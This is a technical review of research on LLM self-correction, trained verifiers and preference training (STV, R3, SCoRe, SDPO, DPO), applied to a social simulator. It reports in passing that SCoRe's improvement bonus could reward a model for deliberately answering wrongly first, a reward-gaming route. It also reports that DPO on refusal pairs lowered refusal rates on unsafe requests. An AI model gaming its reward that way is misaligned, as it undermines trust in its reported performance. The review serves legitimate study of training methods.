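An acceptance test acts only after the refiner has rewritten a response, and it would be better not to send a good response to the refiner at all. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, analysed loops that translate arguments into a formal language that a proof-checking program can read. Their loop stops as soon as a translation passes every check. They prove that, with this rule, the loop can damage a correct first draft only if a check wrongly rejects that draft.

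When a correct answer is wrongly rejected, a bad rewrite can replace it if no check covers that kind of change, the relevant check misses it, or the acceptance rule puts another goal first. Xu and colleagues' rule has the last problem, because it keeps any version that comes closer to passing the proof checker, even if the judges have flagged a change in meaning. A simulator that ranked general quality above fidelity to the persona would have the same problem. Adding checks doesn't necessarily make the process safer, since each one can reject correct answers and expose them to more rewriting.

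### How STV trains a verifier

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, start from an asymmetry. A model often can't find the flaw in its own solution, but it can if it also sees a correct solution, because it then only has to compare the two. STV turns this into training data for the verifier:

1. A generator, the model that solves the problems, writes a solution $r$ to a problem $p$.
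2. A teacher sees $p$, $r$ and a reference solution $y^\star$, and assigns probabilities to possible verdicts and feedback.
3. A student sees only $p$ and $r$, and writes its own verdict and feedback. Student and teacher are the same model with different prompts.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, along the text that the student itself wrote.
5. A reinforcement learning term also rewards the student when its verdict is correct.

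The loss for the student's weights $\theta$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STV}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(p,r)}\, D\big(V_\theta(\cdot \mid p, r)\,\|\,V^\star(\cdot \mid p, r, y^\star)\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)$$

$V_\theta$ is the student and $V^\star$ the teacher. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the verdict reward. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions. If it accepts a solution, the loop ends. If it rejects one, the generator revises it using the feedback, and the revision replaces the old version without being compared to it. STV therefore protects right answers by not revising solutions the verifier accepts, whereas Refine-n-Judge rewrites everything and filters afterwards, and the two methods would be easy to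 combine.

Wu and Raghunathan also tried simpler kinds of training. SFT on teacher-written feedback brought no gain, which they attribute to the data being off-policy. The student learns to continue the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own, and once these diverge from the teacher's, it is continuing text unlike any it saw in training.

Reinforcement learning on verdict accuracy alone helped only marginally. A correct verdict can show that a solution is wrong without identifying the faulty step, so this reward does not train the verifier to write feedback that the generator can use. Two related studies also suggest that specific criticism is what matters. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a model to answer as it would after seeing extra context. Step-by-step criticism of the model's attempt outperformed the reference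 solution as context by 5.27 percentage points. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) found that a critique made words such as "Wait" and "However" two to three times as likely as normal at the point of an error, while the reference solution alone did not.

### Results on problems the model rarely solves

The main tests used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier on competition mathematics problems. Wu and Raghunathan sorted the problems by how often the model solved them in 32 attempts. The "Hard" set contained problems it solved at least once but less than 20% of the time, and the "Hardest" set those it never solved. Each set had about 150 test problems.

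With an untrained verifier, accuracy soon stopped rising, reaching 20.6% on Hard. With STV, it kept rising for more than 20 rounds, to 27.4% on Hard and 5.5% on Hardest. The Hard result is about a third higher than with the untrained verifier, and the doubling that Wu and Raghunathan report is the upper end of the gains. The much larger Qwen3-32B, answering once without a verifier, scored 17.8% on Hard and 2.7% on Hardest.

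The gains were bigger on SciKnowEval, a benchmark of questions in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, which they split in the same way:

| Generator and verifier | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with STV verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 8.0% | 23.6% |

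The comparison with larger models shows that a good verifier can make up for a model's smaller size, but it doesn't show that this takes less compute, because the small model may write and check a solution 20 times while the large ones answer once. A fairer test used equal compute to compare refinement with sampling several fresh answers from the same model and letting the verifier choose. Refinement did better with the untrained generator but worse with one trained only to get its first answer right, apparently because that model had never learned to use feedback.

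STV improved both the verifier's feedback and its verdicts. When Wu and Raghunathan replaced all verdicts with correct ones, the untrained verifier's feedback added 5.2 points on Hard compared with just telling the generator that its solution seemed wrong, and STV's feedback added another 3.2. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, three to five times as many of STV's acceptances were correct. With the untrained verifier, scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat, similar to what Jane Pan and colleagues saw with edited essays.

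The trained feedback is still far from perfect. In one example about a slow watch, it reaches the right verdict but contradicts itself, marking an elapsed time of 140 hours as incorrect and then calculating the correct time as 140 hours.

### Training the generator inside the loop

Wu and Raghunathan then also trained the generator. They started with one that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and had it solve problems over several rounds with feedback from a frozen STV verifier. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right.

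Besides getting better at using feedback, the generator gave better first answers with no verifier present, improving from 36.7% to 47.7% on Hard and from 10.7% to 14.7% on Hardest. The same amount of extra ordinary training produced no improvement. A simulator needs this kind of improvement in first answers.

Surprisingly little of this gain depended on STV. When the generator received feedback from itself, without a trained verifier or any reference solutions, its first-answer accuracy on both sets together rose from 23.7% to 29.8%. With STV it rose to 31.2%. So about four fifths of the gain came from training the model on its own corrections. But the training still rewarded final answers by checking them against an answer key, which a social simulation doesn't have.

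### R3 and corrections from a stronger teacher

A stronger model can supply corrections when the model being trained can't produce good ones. *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called R3. A 7-billion-parameter model answers an arithmetic problem. If the answer is wrong or badly formatted, a teacher (Amazon's Nova Premier or DeepSeek-R1) explains the errors and rewrites the response. The rewrite is used for training only if its answer is correct. Otherwise the teacher tries again. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewrite, and SFT reinforces it.

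With Nova Premier as teacher, just 700 problems and about $21 of computing raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 83.1% to 88.3% on the GSM8K word problems and from 40.7% to 53.3% on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words. But the model got worse on three competition benchmarks, including AIME 2025, where it fell from 20.0% to 16.7%. The paper's headline gain on AIME 2025, to 30.0%, came with the other teacher, which brought no improvement on the letter puzzle. AIME 2025 has only about 30 problems, so the drop amounts to one problem and the gain to three.

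Wang, Xie and colleagues also tested whether rewriting drafts works better than having the teacher answer the problems directly, this time with a mathematical version of Qwen. Training on Nova Premier's own solutions to the same 700 problems did as well as R3 on GSM8K (90.5% against 90.1%) but much worse on the harder MATH 500 (58.6% against 71.6%). The MATH 500 result favours rewriting, but R3 also used DPO while the alternative used only SFT, so R3's advantage may have come more from training on the contrast between draft and rewrite than from the rewriting itself.

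Checking only the final answer can miss errors in the reasoning. Wang, Xie and colleagues read 164 cases by hand and found 23 in which the first accepted response reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Further refinement reduced this to eight. An acceptance test that checked only Marek's decision would miss the same kind of error, because he might rightly refuse the driving job while giving a reason that contradicts his profile.

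### Which gains could carry over to social behaviour

STV uses correct answers for the teacher's reference solutions, the verdict reward, and the generator's training. R3 needs them to filter its rewrites. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether their method would work for open-ended tasks.

The most encouraging evidence on tasks without an answer key comes from Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. They trained a critic to help Qwen3-8B with creative writing and research reports. The critic earns a high reward when its criticism identifies a real weakness, the writer acts on it, and that aspect of the text improves. A judge that isn't shown the criticism then compares the draft with the revision, and only preferred revisions become DPO pairs. After three rounds of alternately training the critic and the writer, the writer's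 WritingBench score rose from 72.3 to 76.7.

Unlike Refine-n-Judge, the STV paper also includes a small but useful human evaluation. Three students compared texts for 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the model trained with the new critic on 42 prompts and the original model on 3. They also preferred the version with alternating training to the simpler one, by 36 to 5.

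Criticism specific to the text mattered here as well. Before the writer was trained, revising with the critic's comments gained 2.78 points. Revising with comments meant for a different text gained 0.55, less than the 0.97 from revising with no comments. An untrained but much larger critic, combined with the same acceptance test and DPO, produced about 70% of the final improvement, so a simulator could get much of the benefit without training a verifier.

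However, these readers were judging writing, and Kim and colleagues didn't test dialogue. Good writing can conflict with believable behaviour, as with the taciturn welder.

Records of real behaviour might replace reference solutions. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 LLM judges an example of a good answer to consult, which raised their agreement with human choices from 73.7% to 79.1%. Models that judged their own training data also improved more with such examples, though the benefit was smaller on creative tasks for one of the two models.

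In a simulation, however, such an example would show only what one person did. If a verifier treated one player's contribution of five tokens in the public goods game as the right answer, it would push every agent towards contributing five.

That leaves two cases where an acceptance test has something definite to check. The first is when a response plainly contradicts the profile, the budget or the rules of the scenario. STV's method might work here, because a researcher can plant contradictions in otherwise good responses, show the teacher where they are, and train the student to find them without being told. This is untested, but the training data would be easy to produce.

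The other is the population as a whole. A researcher could test each complete round of training by comparing the simulation with human data before and after tuning, as the public goods results would allow. They would keep the round's adapter only if it brought the simulated population closer to human data that the loop hadn't used.

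## Why supervised training on a model's own corrections can fail, as SCoRe found

An acceptance test can keep bad rewrites out of the training data, but a model may still learn the wrong behavior from good ones. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered this problem in 2024 while trying to teach a model to correct its own drafts without outside feedback. Supervised fine-tuning on corrections that an answer key had confirmed barely improved the model's ability to correct itself. Their reinforcement learning method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), worked better.

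SCoRe trains a model to revise a draft, whereas VR²T trains the backbone model to answer well the first time, so not all of SCoRe's lessons apply to VR²T. Some experiments from 2026 are a closer match.

### How the SFT data was built

Gemini 1.5 Flash attempted problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and then tried each one again after an instruction to look for errors. Kumar and colleagues made two kinds of training data from the results:

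- For STaR, named after an earlier method, they kept only the transcripts in which a wrong first attempt became right. They collected data and trained three times.
- For Pair-SFT, they matched wrong answers with right ones, creating revisions that the model had never actually made. They trained once.

Both kinds teach the model to write a right answer after a prompt that contains a wrong draft. A variant of each adds examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model to leave good answers alone as well. The researchers then tested every version on 500 other problems. The last two columns below are shares of all problems, not of the right or wrong answers alone.

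| Training | Right at first try | Right at second try | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

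Before training, the model's second attempts were much less accurate than its first. Training with STaR widened the gap slightly, probably because every first attempt in its data needed changing. Adding examples in which both attempts were right nearly stopped the model from spoiling right answers, but it also halved the number of wrong answers it fixed. When the same kind of examples were added to Pair-SFT's data, the model never fixed a wrong answer or spoiled a right one.

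Pair-SFT did best of the supervised fine-tuning methods, but its accuracy rose only 1.8 points from the first attempt to the second, a net gain of nine problems out of 500. Its improvement over the untrained model came mostly from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones.

### Training drafts that no longer match

The drafts in the training data came from the original model. Training changes the model, so it soon makes different mistakes from the ones it was trained to correct. Kumar and colleagues tested this by giving the Pair-SFT model two sets of drafts, a fixed set from the original model and its own current ones. As training went on, it corrected more of the fixed drafts, even on problems it hadn't trained on, but its correction rate on its own drafts fell substantially.

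The same pattern appeared with Gemini 1.0 Pro on programming. Pair-SFT raised the share of faulty programs the model could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%, but another model had written those programs. When the model revised its own programs on the HumanEval benchmark, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, whereas revision had helped the model before Pair-SFT. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the fall is just three problems. Still, a test using only the other model's programs would have made Pair-SFT look nearly as good as SCoRe.

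### Learning to make almost no edits

Kumar and colleagues also measured how much the text changed between attempts. The untrained model sometimes made large changes, while the fine-tuned models often returned the draft unchanged. Plain STaR is a partial exception, since a quarter of its answers still changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also collapse to making no edits, even though training on fresh drafts solves the mismatch. It raised accuracy at both attempts, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model changed its answer less and less often. On the training problems, a model can get full reward either by learning to correct itself or by getting the answer right at once and repeating it, and the reward doesn't favour learning to correct.

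### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe first makes the model improve its second attempts without improving its drafts. Let $m(r)$ be 1 if a response is right and 0 if it is wrong. With $r$ as the first attempt and $r'$ as the second, stage one maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[m(r') - \beta_2\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid p)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid p)\big)\Big]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model's first attempts move away from the original model's, and $\beta_2$ sets the size of the penalty. Because the penalty keeps the first attempts from changing much, the model can increase its reward only by revising better.

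Stage two rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement, $\alpha\,(m(r') - m(r))$. Kumar and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ above 1. With $\alpha = 2$, the rewards are:

| First attempt, second attempt | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 3 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |

The bonus heavily penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one. It also rewards a wrong answer followed by a right one more than two right answers, so a model could in principle get a higher reward by answering wrongly first. A penalty for moving away from the reference model limits this. First-try accuracy on MATH was 60.0% with or without the bonus, so there is no sign that it happened.

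With the full SCoRe method, accuracy rose 4.4 points from the first attempt to the second. The gain fell to 2.2 points without stage one and to 2.6 without the bonus. Using STaR instead of reinforcement learning in stage two also reduced the gain to 2.2 points, and accuracy was lower on both attempts.

The paper's main reported improvement on MATH is 15.6 points, the difference between SCoRe's gain of 4.4 points from revising its answers and the untrained model's loss of 11.2. Of those 15.6 points, 14.4 come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. Prompting alone could prevent much of the loss, since the untrained model lost only 1.0 point with Self-Refine. SCoRe taught more correction on HumanEval, where its second attempts fixed 15.2% of the problems and got 3.0% wrong that had been right, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

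In another ablation, Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the first attempt alone, and first-try accuracy reached 61.8%, higher than SCoRe's. This may be the most useful figure for a simulator, which mostly needs better first answers.

Training without reinforcement learning can also teach correction if it covers when to revise. *ReVISE* (Lee, Oh et al., 2025) trained Llama models to end each answer with a marker meaning either "stop" or "revise". The models learned which marker to use from preference pairs built on their own right and wrong answers, and then learned to follow "revise" with a reference solution. Llama-3.1-8B reached 33.6% on 500 MATH problems, against 30.4% with a version of STaR and 27.8% with ordinary SFT. But the corrections used in training were reference solutions rather than the model's own, and these accuracies don't separate better revision from better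 first answers.

### Two later results that seem to conflict

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, got much better results from SFT. The benchmark plants the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measures how often the model still reaches the right answer. The "blind spot" is

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

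The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special reasoning training. Tsui traces it to the training examples for such models, which almost never contain words like "Wait" or "However" that signal a correction. Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot was 76.0% smaller after fine-tuning on just 5,306 solutions generated by reasoning models, where such words are common.

Part of that reduction comes from the way the blind spot is calculated. On school-level word problems, the tuned model's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message, which by itself shrinks the blind spot. But its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own answer, so most of the improvement is real.

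McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, fine-tuned the same model with less success. Steering adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity at every token, in this case to push it towards an unrelated topic. When asked to explain probability, a larger Llama model began describing body positions instead. Models occasionally break off, write something like "wait, that's not right", and start again.

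To encourage self-correction, McKenzie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write responses that wander off topic, admit the mistake and then answer properly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B only on the correction part, so that it wouldn't learn to wander. The more of these examples the training data contained, the more often the model restarted its answer under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat.

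### How the three results can all hold

To fix an error, a model has to start a correction, and the correction has to succeed:

$$\text{share fixed} = \text{share of corrections started} \times \text{share that succeed}$$

SFT seems to change how often a model starts a correction far more easily than how often the correction succeeds. This is an inference from the three experiments, which differ in several ways:

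| Experiment | Source of the corrections | Errors in the test | Result of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | The model itself | The model's own | Less damage, few extra fixes |
| Tsui | Reasoning models | Planted in the model's answer | Many more fixes |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Caused by continuing steering | More restarts, same success rate |

In Tsui's test, the model could often fix the same error when it appeared in the user's message. It had the ability but didn't use it, so it fixed more errors when it started more corrections. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

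In the steering experiment, the steering that caused the error stayed active while the model tried to recover. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this may have limited how often it succeeded, or that the model learned the wording of corrections but not how to carry them out. A test with the larger Llama-3.3-70B supports the first explanation. When the model continued its off-topic text without steering, about 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% with steering. Nobody has run this test on the fine-tuned model, and both explanations could be partly right.

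Kumar and colleagues were trying to fix the hardest kind of error, the mistakes a model makes naturally, because the model often can't recognise them. Tsui found that models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own natural errors, even when the errors appeared in the user's message. If a model can't tell which answers are wrong, correcting more of them also spoils more right answers, so the easiest way for it to improve is to leave its drafts unchanged.

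The source of the corrections may also matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the corrections in both later experiments came from stronger models. A useful experiment would be to train one copy of a model on its own corrections and another copy on a stronger model's, then test both on planted and natural errors.

### Training first answers on rewrites

Like VR²T, two methods from 2026 use feedback on a draft to improve the model's first answer. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write a draft, receive a critique from a much larger model, and rewrite the draft. They then trained it to produce the rewrite from the original prompt alone. Unlike VR²T, their method scores each rewrite and weights it by how far its score exceeds the drafts' average.

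Comparing rewrites with drafts is important when the critiques are good. Suppose all eight rewrites of an answer are right but only two of the eight drafts were. If the method compared the rewrites with each other, each would have a weight of zero and the model would learn nothing. Because the method compares them with the drafts instead, each rewrite has a weight of 0.75.

On a logic puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, first-answer accuracy rose from 5.8% to 80.2%, compared with 37.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The gap was much smaller on MATH (54.8% compared with 52.6%). Scores also rose on two creative writing benchmarks, which are closer to social simulation, but language models did the scoring.

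Plain SFT on the correct rewrites did worse than this method on both the logic puzzle and mathematics. Song and colleagues attribute this to SFT not using the failed rewrites, which means the model can't learn from comparing them with the correct ones.

They also tested whether it matters that the model sees a critique when it produces a rewrite but has to reproduce the rewrite without one. The standard statistical remedy weights each example by the rewrite's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. These ratios quickly become extreme. If every token in a 100-token rewrite is 5% less likely without the critique, the ratio is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. Training was more stable and gave better results without this remedy, so a rewrite doesn't have to be strictly on-policy to be useful.

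Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid training on rewritten text altogether. Their method, SDPO, uses self-distillation, which adjusts the original draft's token probabilities in the light of the feedback. They compared this with SFT on successful rewrites, using Qwen3-8B and programming problems:

| Training | Programming | Average on four other tests | Creative writing (one of the four) |
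|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 | 13.7 |
| SFT on successful rewrites | 42.7 | 41.4 | 8.9 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 | 10.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 | 11.1 |

SFT achieved about 70% of SDPO's improvement and slightly outperformed GRPO, so training on a model's own corrections can clearly improve its first answers when a reliable test filters them. But SFT also did the most damage to other abilities, especially creative writing, which is a concern for anyone tuning a model to play varied characters. SDPO may not suit simulators either, since similar self-distillation failed in Ditto's ablations, where the feedback came from a judge.

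Newer variants also require a way to tell which answers are right. *A Brief Overview* (2026) describes SD-Zero, in which one model writes an answer and then revises it, given only whether the first answer was right. *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) applies a form of supervised fine-tuning to correct responses and self-distillation to incorrect ones. A social simulator would need a dependable verifier to use either method.

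### What carries over to VR²T

Nobody has looked for SCoRe's failures in VR²T, so the following is inference from its design and from these related experiments.

The kind of draft mismatch that hurt SCoRe's baselines can't affect VR²T's tuned backbone model, because that model never receives a draft as input. A milder version could occur if the tuner keeps using old tuples, whose rewrites correct mistakes the model no longer makes. Collecting fresh responses each round should largely prevent this.

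The collapse to making no edits doesn't apply to the backbone model's first answers either, but the refiner could have a similar problem. Hübotter and colleagues found that when the model was given its original attempt along with the feedback, its new program produced the same result as the old one 30.0% of the time, compared with 10.1% without the attempt. Including the attempt during training also made the model less accurate and its outputs less varied. VR²T's refiner always gets the draft, so it may change too little. A simulator could try giving the refiner only the prompt and the explanation, as Ditto does.

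If the backbone model is also the refiner, its size matters. SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, apparently because such a small model makes poor use of feedback. Qwen2.5-1.5B is also one of the two models in the VR²T test by Wang and colleagues. Weak self-generated corrections could help explain why SFT gained so little in that test, but not why DPO did far better on corrections from the same loop.

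Updating the refiner along with the backbone model could also cause trouble. When Hübotter and colleagues let the model that supplied the corrected probabilities change freely with the one being trained, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy was 36.1%. Freezing the supplying model raised the best accuracy to 48.8%, and keeping it close to its starting point raised it to 50.6%. Freezing VR²T's refiner, or at least updating it slowly, would be safer.

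VR²T's training data leaves out the responses that the verifier accepted, much as STaR's lacks right-to-right examples. The backbone model doesn't decide whether to revise, so the danger is that it gets worse at what it already does well, rather than that it revises needlessly. Adding some high-scoring responses to the SFT data would be an easy precaution.

VR²T could also teach the wording of a correction without the judgement behind it, as may have happened in the steering experiment. After training on many rewrites like Marek's, the agents might turn down more jobs and mention a missing driving licence more often, even for jobs that involve no driving. A judge that saw only the driving jobs would record an improvement. To catch this, a researcher could offer Marek pairs of jobs that differ only in whether they require a licence, and check that training makes him more likely to refuse only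 the one that does.

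## What DPO learns from a response and its corrected version

DPO did far better than SFT in the VR²T test, but it trains the model away from the draft, which is risky when the draft and the rewrite are very similar. A refiner often changes only a few words, and DPO can then make both responses less likely. As a result, the model more often gives other responses, which no verifier has scored.

### How the loss can fall while the rewrite becomes rarer

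The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the rewrite and the draft. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$. Both log-ratios start at 0, where the loss is 0.693. After some training, the rewrite's log-ratio is −2 and the draft's is −12, so the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\,[-2-(-12)]\big) = -\log\sigma(1) \approx 0.313$$

The loss has more than halved, but the rewrite keeps only $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, of its former probability. A training run that made the rewrite much more likely could end with exactly the same loss:

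| | Log-ratio of rewrite | Log-ratio of draft | Rewrite's probability, relative to start | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.693 |
| Both fall | −2 | −12 | 13.5% | 0.313 |
| Rewrite rises, draft falls | 5 | −5 | 14,841% | 0.313 |

In a rewrite of 40 tokens, a fall to 13.5% makes each token only about 5% less likely on average, so it may be less serious than it sounds. But the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so whatever probability the draft and the rewrite lose goes to other responses, and the damage depends on which ones.

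The logarithm also gives the rejected draft a lot of influence. Halving the draft's probability lowers its log-ratio by 0.69, whether the model would have written it once in ten attempts or once in a million. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response therefore affects training disproportionately, and confirms by experiment that probability moves to responses outside the training data.

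### Why similar texts move together

Suppose Marek's draft begins "I can accept the job" and the rewrite begins "I can't accept the job". The words before the first difference have the same probability in both texts, so they cancel out of the DPO loss. Many of the later words also match, and the model processes them in similar ways, so an update that makes the draft less likely tends to make the rewrite less likely too.

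Let $a$ be the gradient of the rewrite's log-probability, which is the direction in which a change to the weights raises it fastest, and let $b$ be the same for the draft. A small DPO update moves the weights along $a - b$, so the rewrite's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\langle a,\, a-b\rangle = \|a\|^2 - \langle a, b\rangle$$

If $a$ has length 1, $b$ has length 1.5 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, this equals 0.25 and the rewrite becomes more likely. If the cosine is 0.9, it equals −0.35 and the rewrite becomes less likely. The draft's log-probability falls further in that case, changing by −0.9, so the gap still widens and the loss still falls. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement.

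SFT has a related problem. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that SFT on preferred answers alone also made the rejected answers more likely, until they were nearly as likely as the preferred ones. Training on a rewrite could likewise make a similar, faulty draft more likely, which may help explain why SFT gained so little in the VR²T test.

### The experiments of 2024

According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), Pal and colleagues showed in their 2024 paper on the Smaug models that DPO can make preferred responses less likely, especially when the preferred and rejected responses are similar. They suggested that the cause was a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one text into the other.

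Later that year, in *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect likelihood displacement and showed that it can occur even with one prompt and one-word answers. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement and trained the models to prefer one answer to another. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings such as "yes", which is harmless. When the small model OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", became much more likely.

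The second result is surprising because both training answers were negative. Razin and colleagues explain it using the vectors that represent words inside the model. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of what the two have in common, including their negative meaning. The update follows the remaining vector, which can point towards "Yes".

For longer responses, they derived a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity):

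$$\text{CHES} = \langle H', H\rangle - \|H'\|^2$$

$H'$ and $H$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected response. The CHES score is the expression for the rewrite's change with the sign reversed and internal vectors in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the preferred response will become less likely. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The higher a group's CHES score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell. When they grouped the pairs by edit distance instead, the preferred responses became more likely in almost every group.

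DPO therefore won't necessarily go wrong when a refiner makes only small edits. But the answers in each UltraFeedback pair were written separately, so even the most similar ones may differ more than a draft and a lightly edited copy.

High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the preferred one, so a refiner that trims rambling drafts may cause more displacement than one that expands short ones. Filtering out pairs with high raw scores would also favour long rewrites, which is a problem when the simulated character should say little, such as a taciturn welder. Razin and colleagues corrected for length when they used the score as a filter.

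### How training on refusals reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. A refusal counted as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals.

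After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests held out from training. Training only on pairs in which both responses were refusals also lowered the rates, as did training only on pairs in which neither was.

A simulator could produce the same kind of pair. Suppose Marek's draft turns down the driving job because the pay is low, and the rewrite turns it down because he has no licence. DPO could make both refusals less likely and acceptance more likely, although both texts contain the right decision. Nobody has tested this in a simulation. If it happens, it should become more common over the rounds, as needless rewrites make up a growing share of the pairs.

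### What a small revision does well

Similar pairs also help because they contain fewer irrelevant differences for the model to learn. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, with a set-up close to VR²T's. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo revised each answer while changing as little as possible. They compared the resulting pairs with pairs of Llama's own answers, where GPT-4-turbo chose the better one, and with pairs in which GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answer without seeing Llama's.

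They also devised a loss called APO-zero, which treats the two responses separately:

$$-\sigma\big(\beta\, g(r')\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\, g(r)\big)$$

The first term falls only if the preferred response becomes more likely, so making the draft less likely doesn't reduce it alone. The table shows the gains in points on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

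| Preferred response | DPO | SFT | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision of the draft | 0.55 and 5.05 | 0.65 and 2.70 | 7.65 and 5.95 |
| The better of two Llama answers | 4.00 and 5.20 | 0.65 and 4.20 | 4.65 and 5.35 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | −5.00 and −3.10 | 2.45 and 5.05 | −1.70 and −4.85 |

With DPO, revisions worked far better than GPT-4-turbo's own answers, so asking a strong model to rewrite drafts can be worthwhile. With SFT, GPT-4-turbo's own answers worked better, since SFT never compares a draft with its revision. But DPO gained much less than APO-zero from the revisions on the June version. On held-out pairs, DPO at first made the preferred responses more likely, as APO-zero did, but later made them less likely. Stopping early might therefore avoid some of the damage.

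These are the best scores from 18 checkpoints, chosen on the benchmark itself, so they overstate how well every method performs. The gap between DPO and APO-zero on revisions also shrank from 7.1 points in June to 0.9 in August, so its true size is hard to judge.

### Remedies for similar pairs

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\phi(r' \mid p)$, to the DPO loss. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this adds 0.2 to the loss in the example where the rewrite's log-ratio falls to −2 and subtracts 0.5 where it rises to 5, so the two outcomes no longer have the same loss. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, preferred answers lost probability under plain DPO but not with this term. Over several rounds of training with the term, accuracy on the GSM8K word problems rose from 55.6% to 81.6%.

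The SFT term also prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised refusal rates further. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the pairs is wasteful when a simulator has to generate every rewrite.

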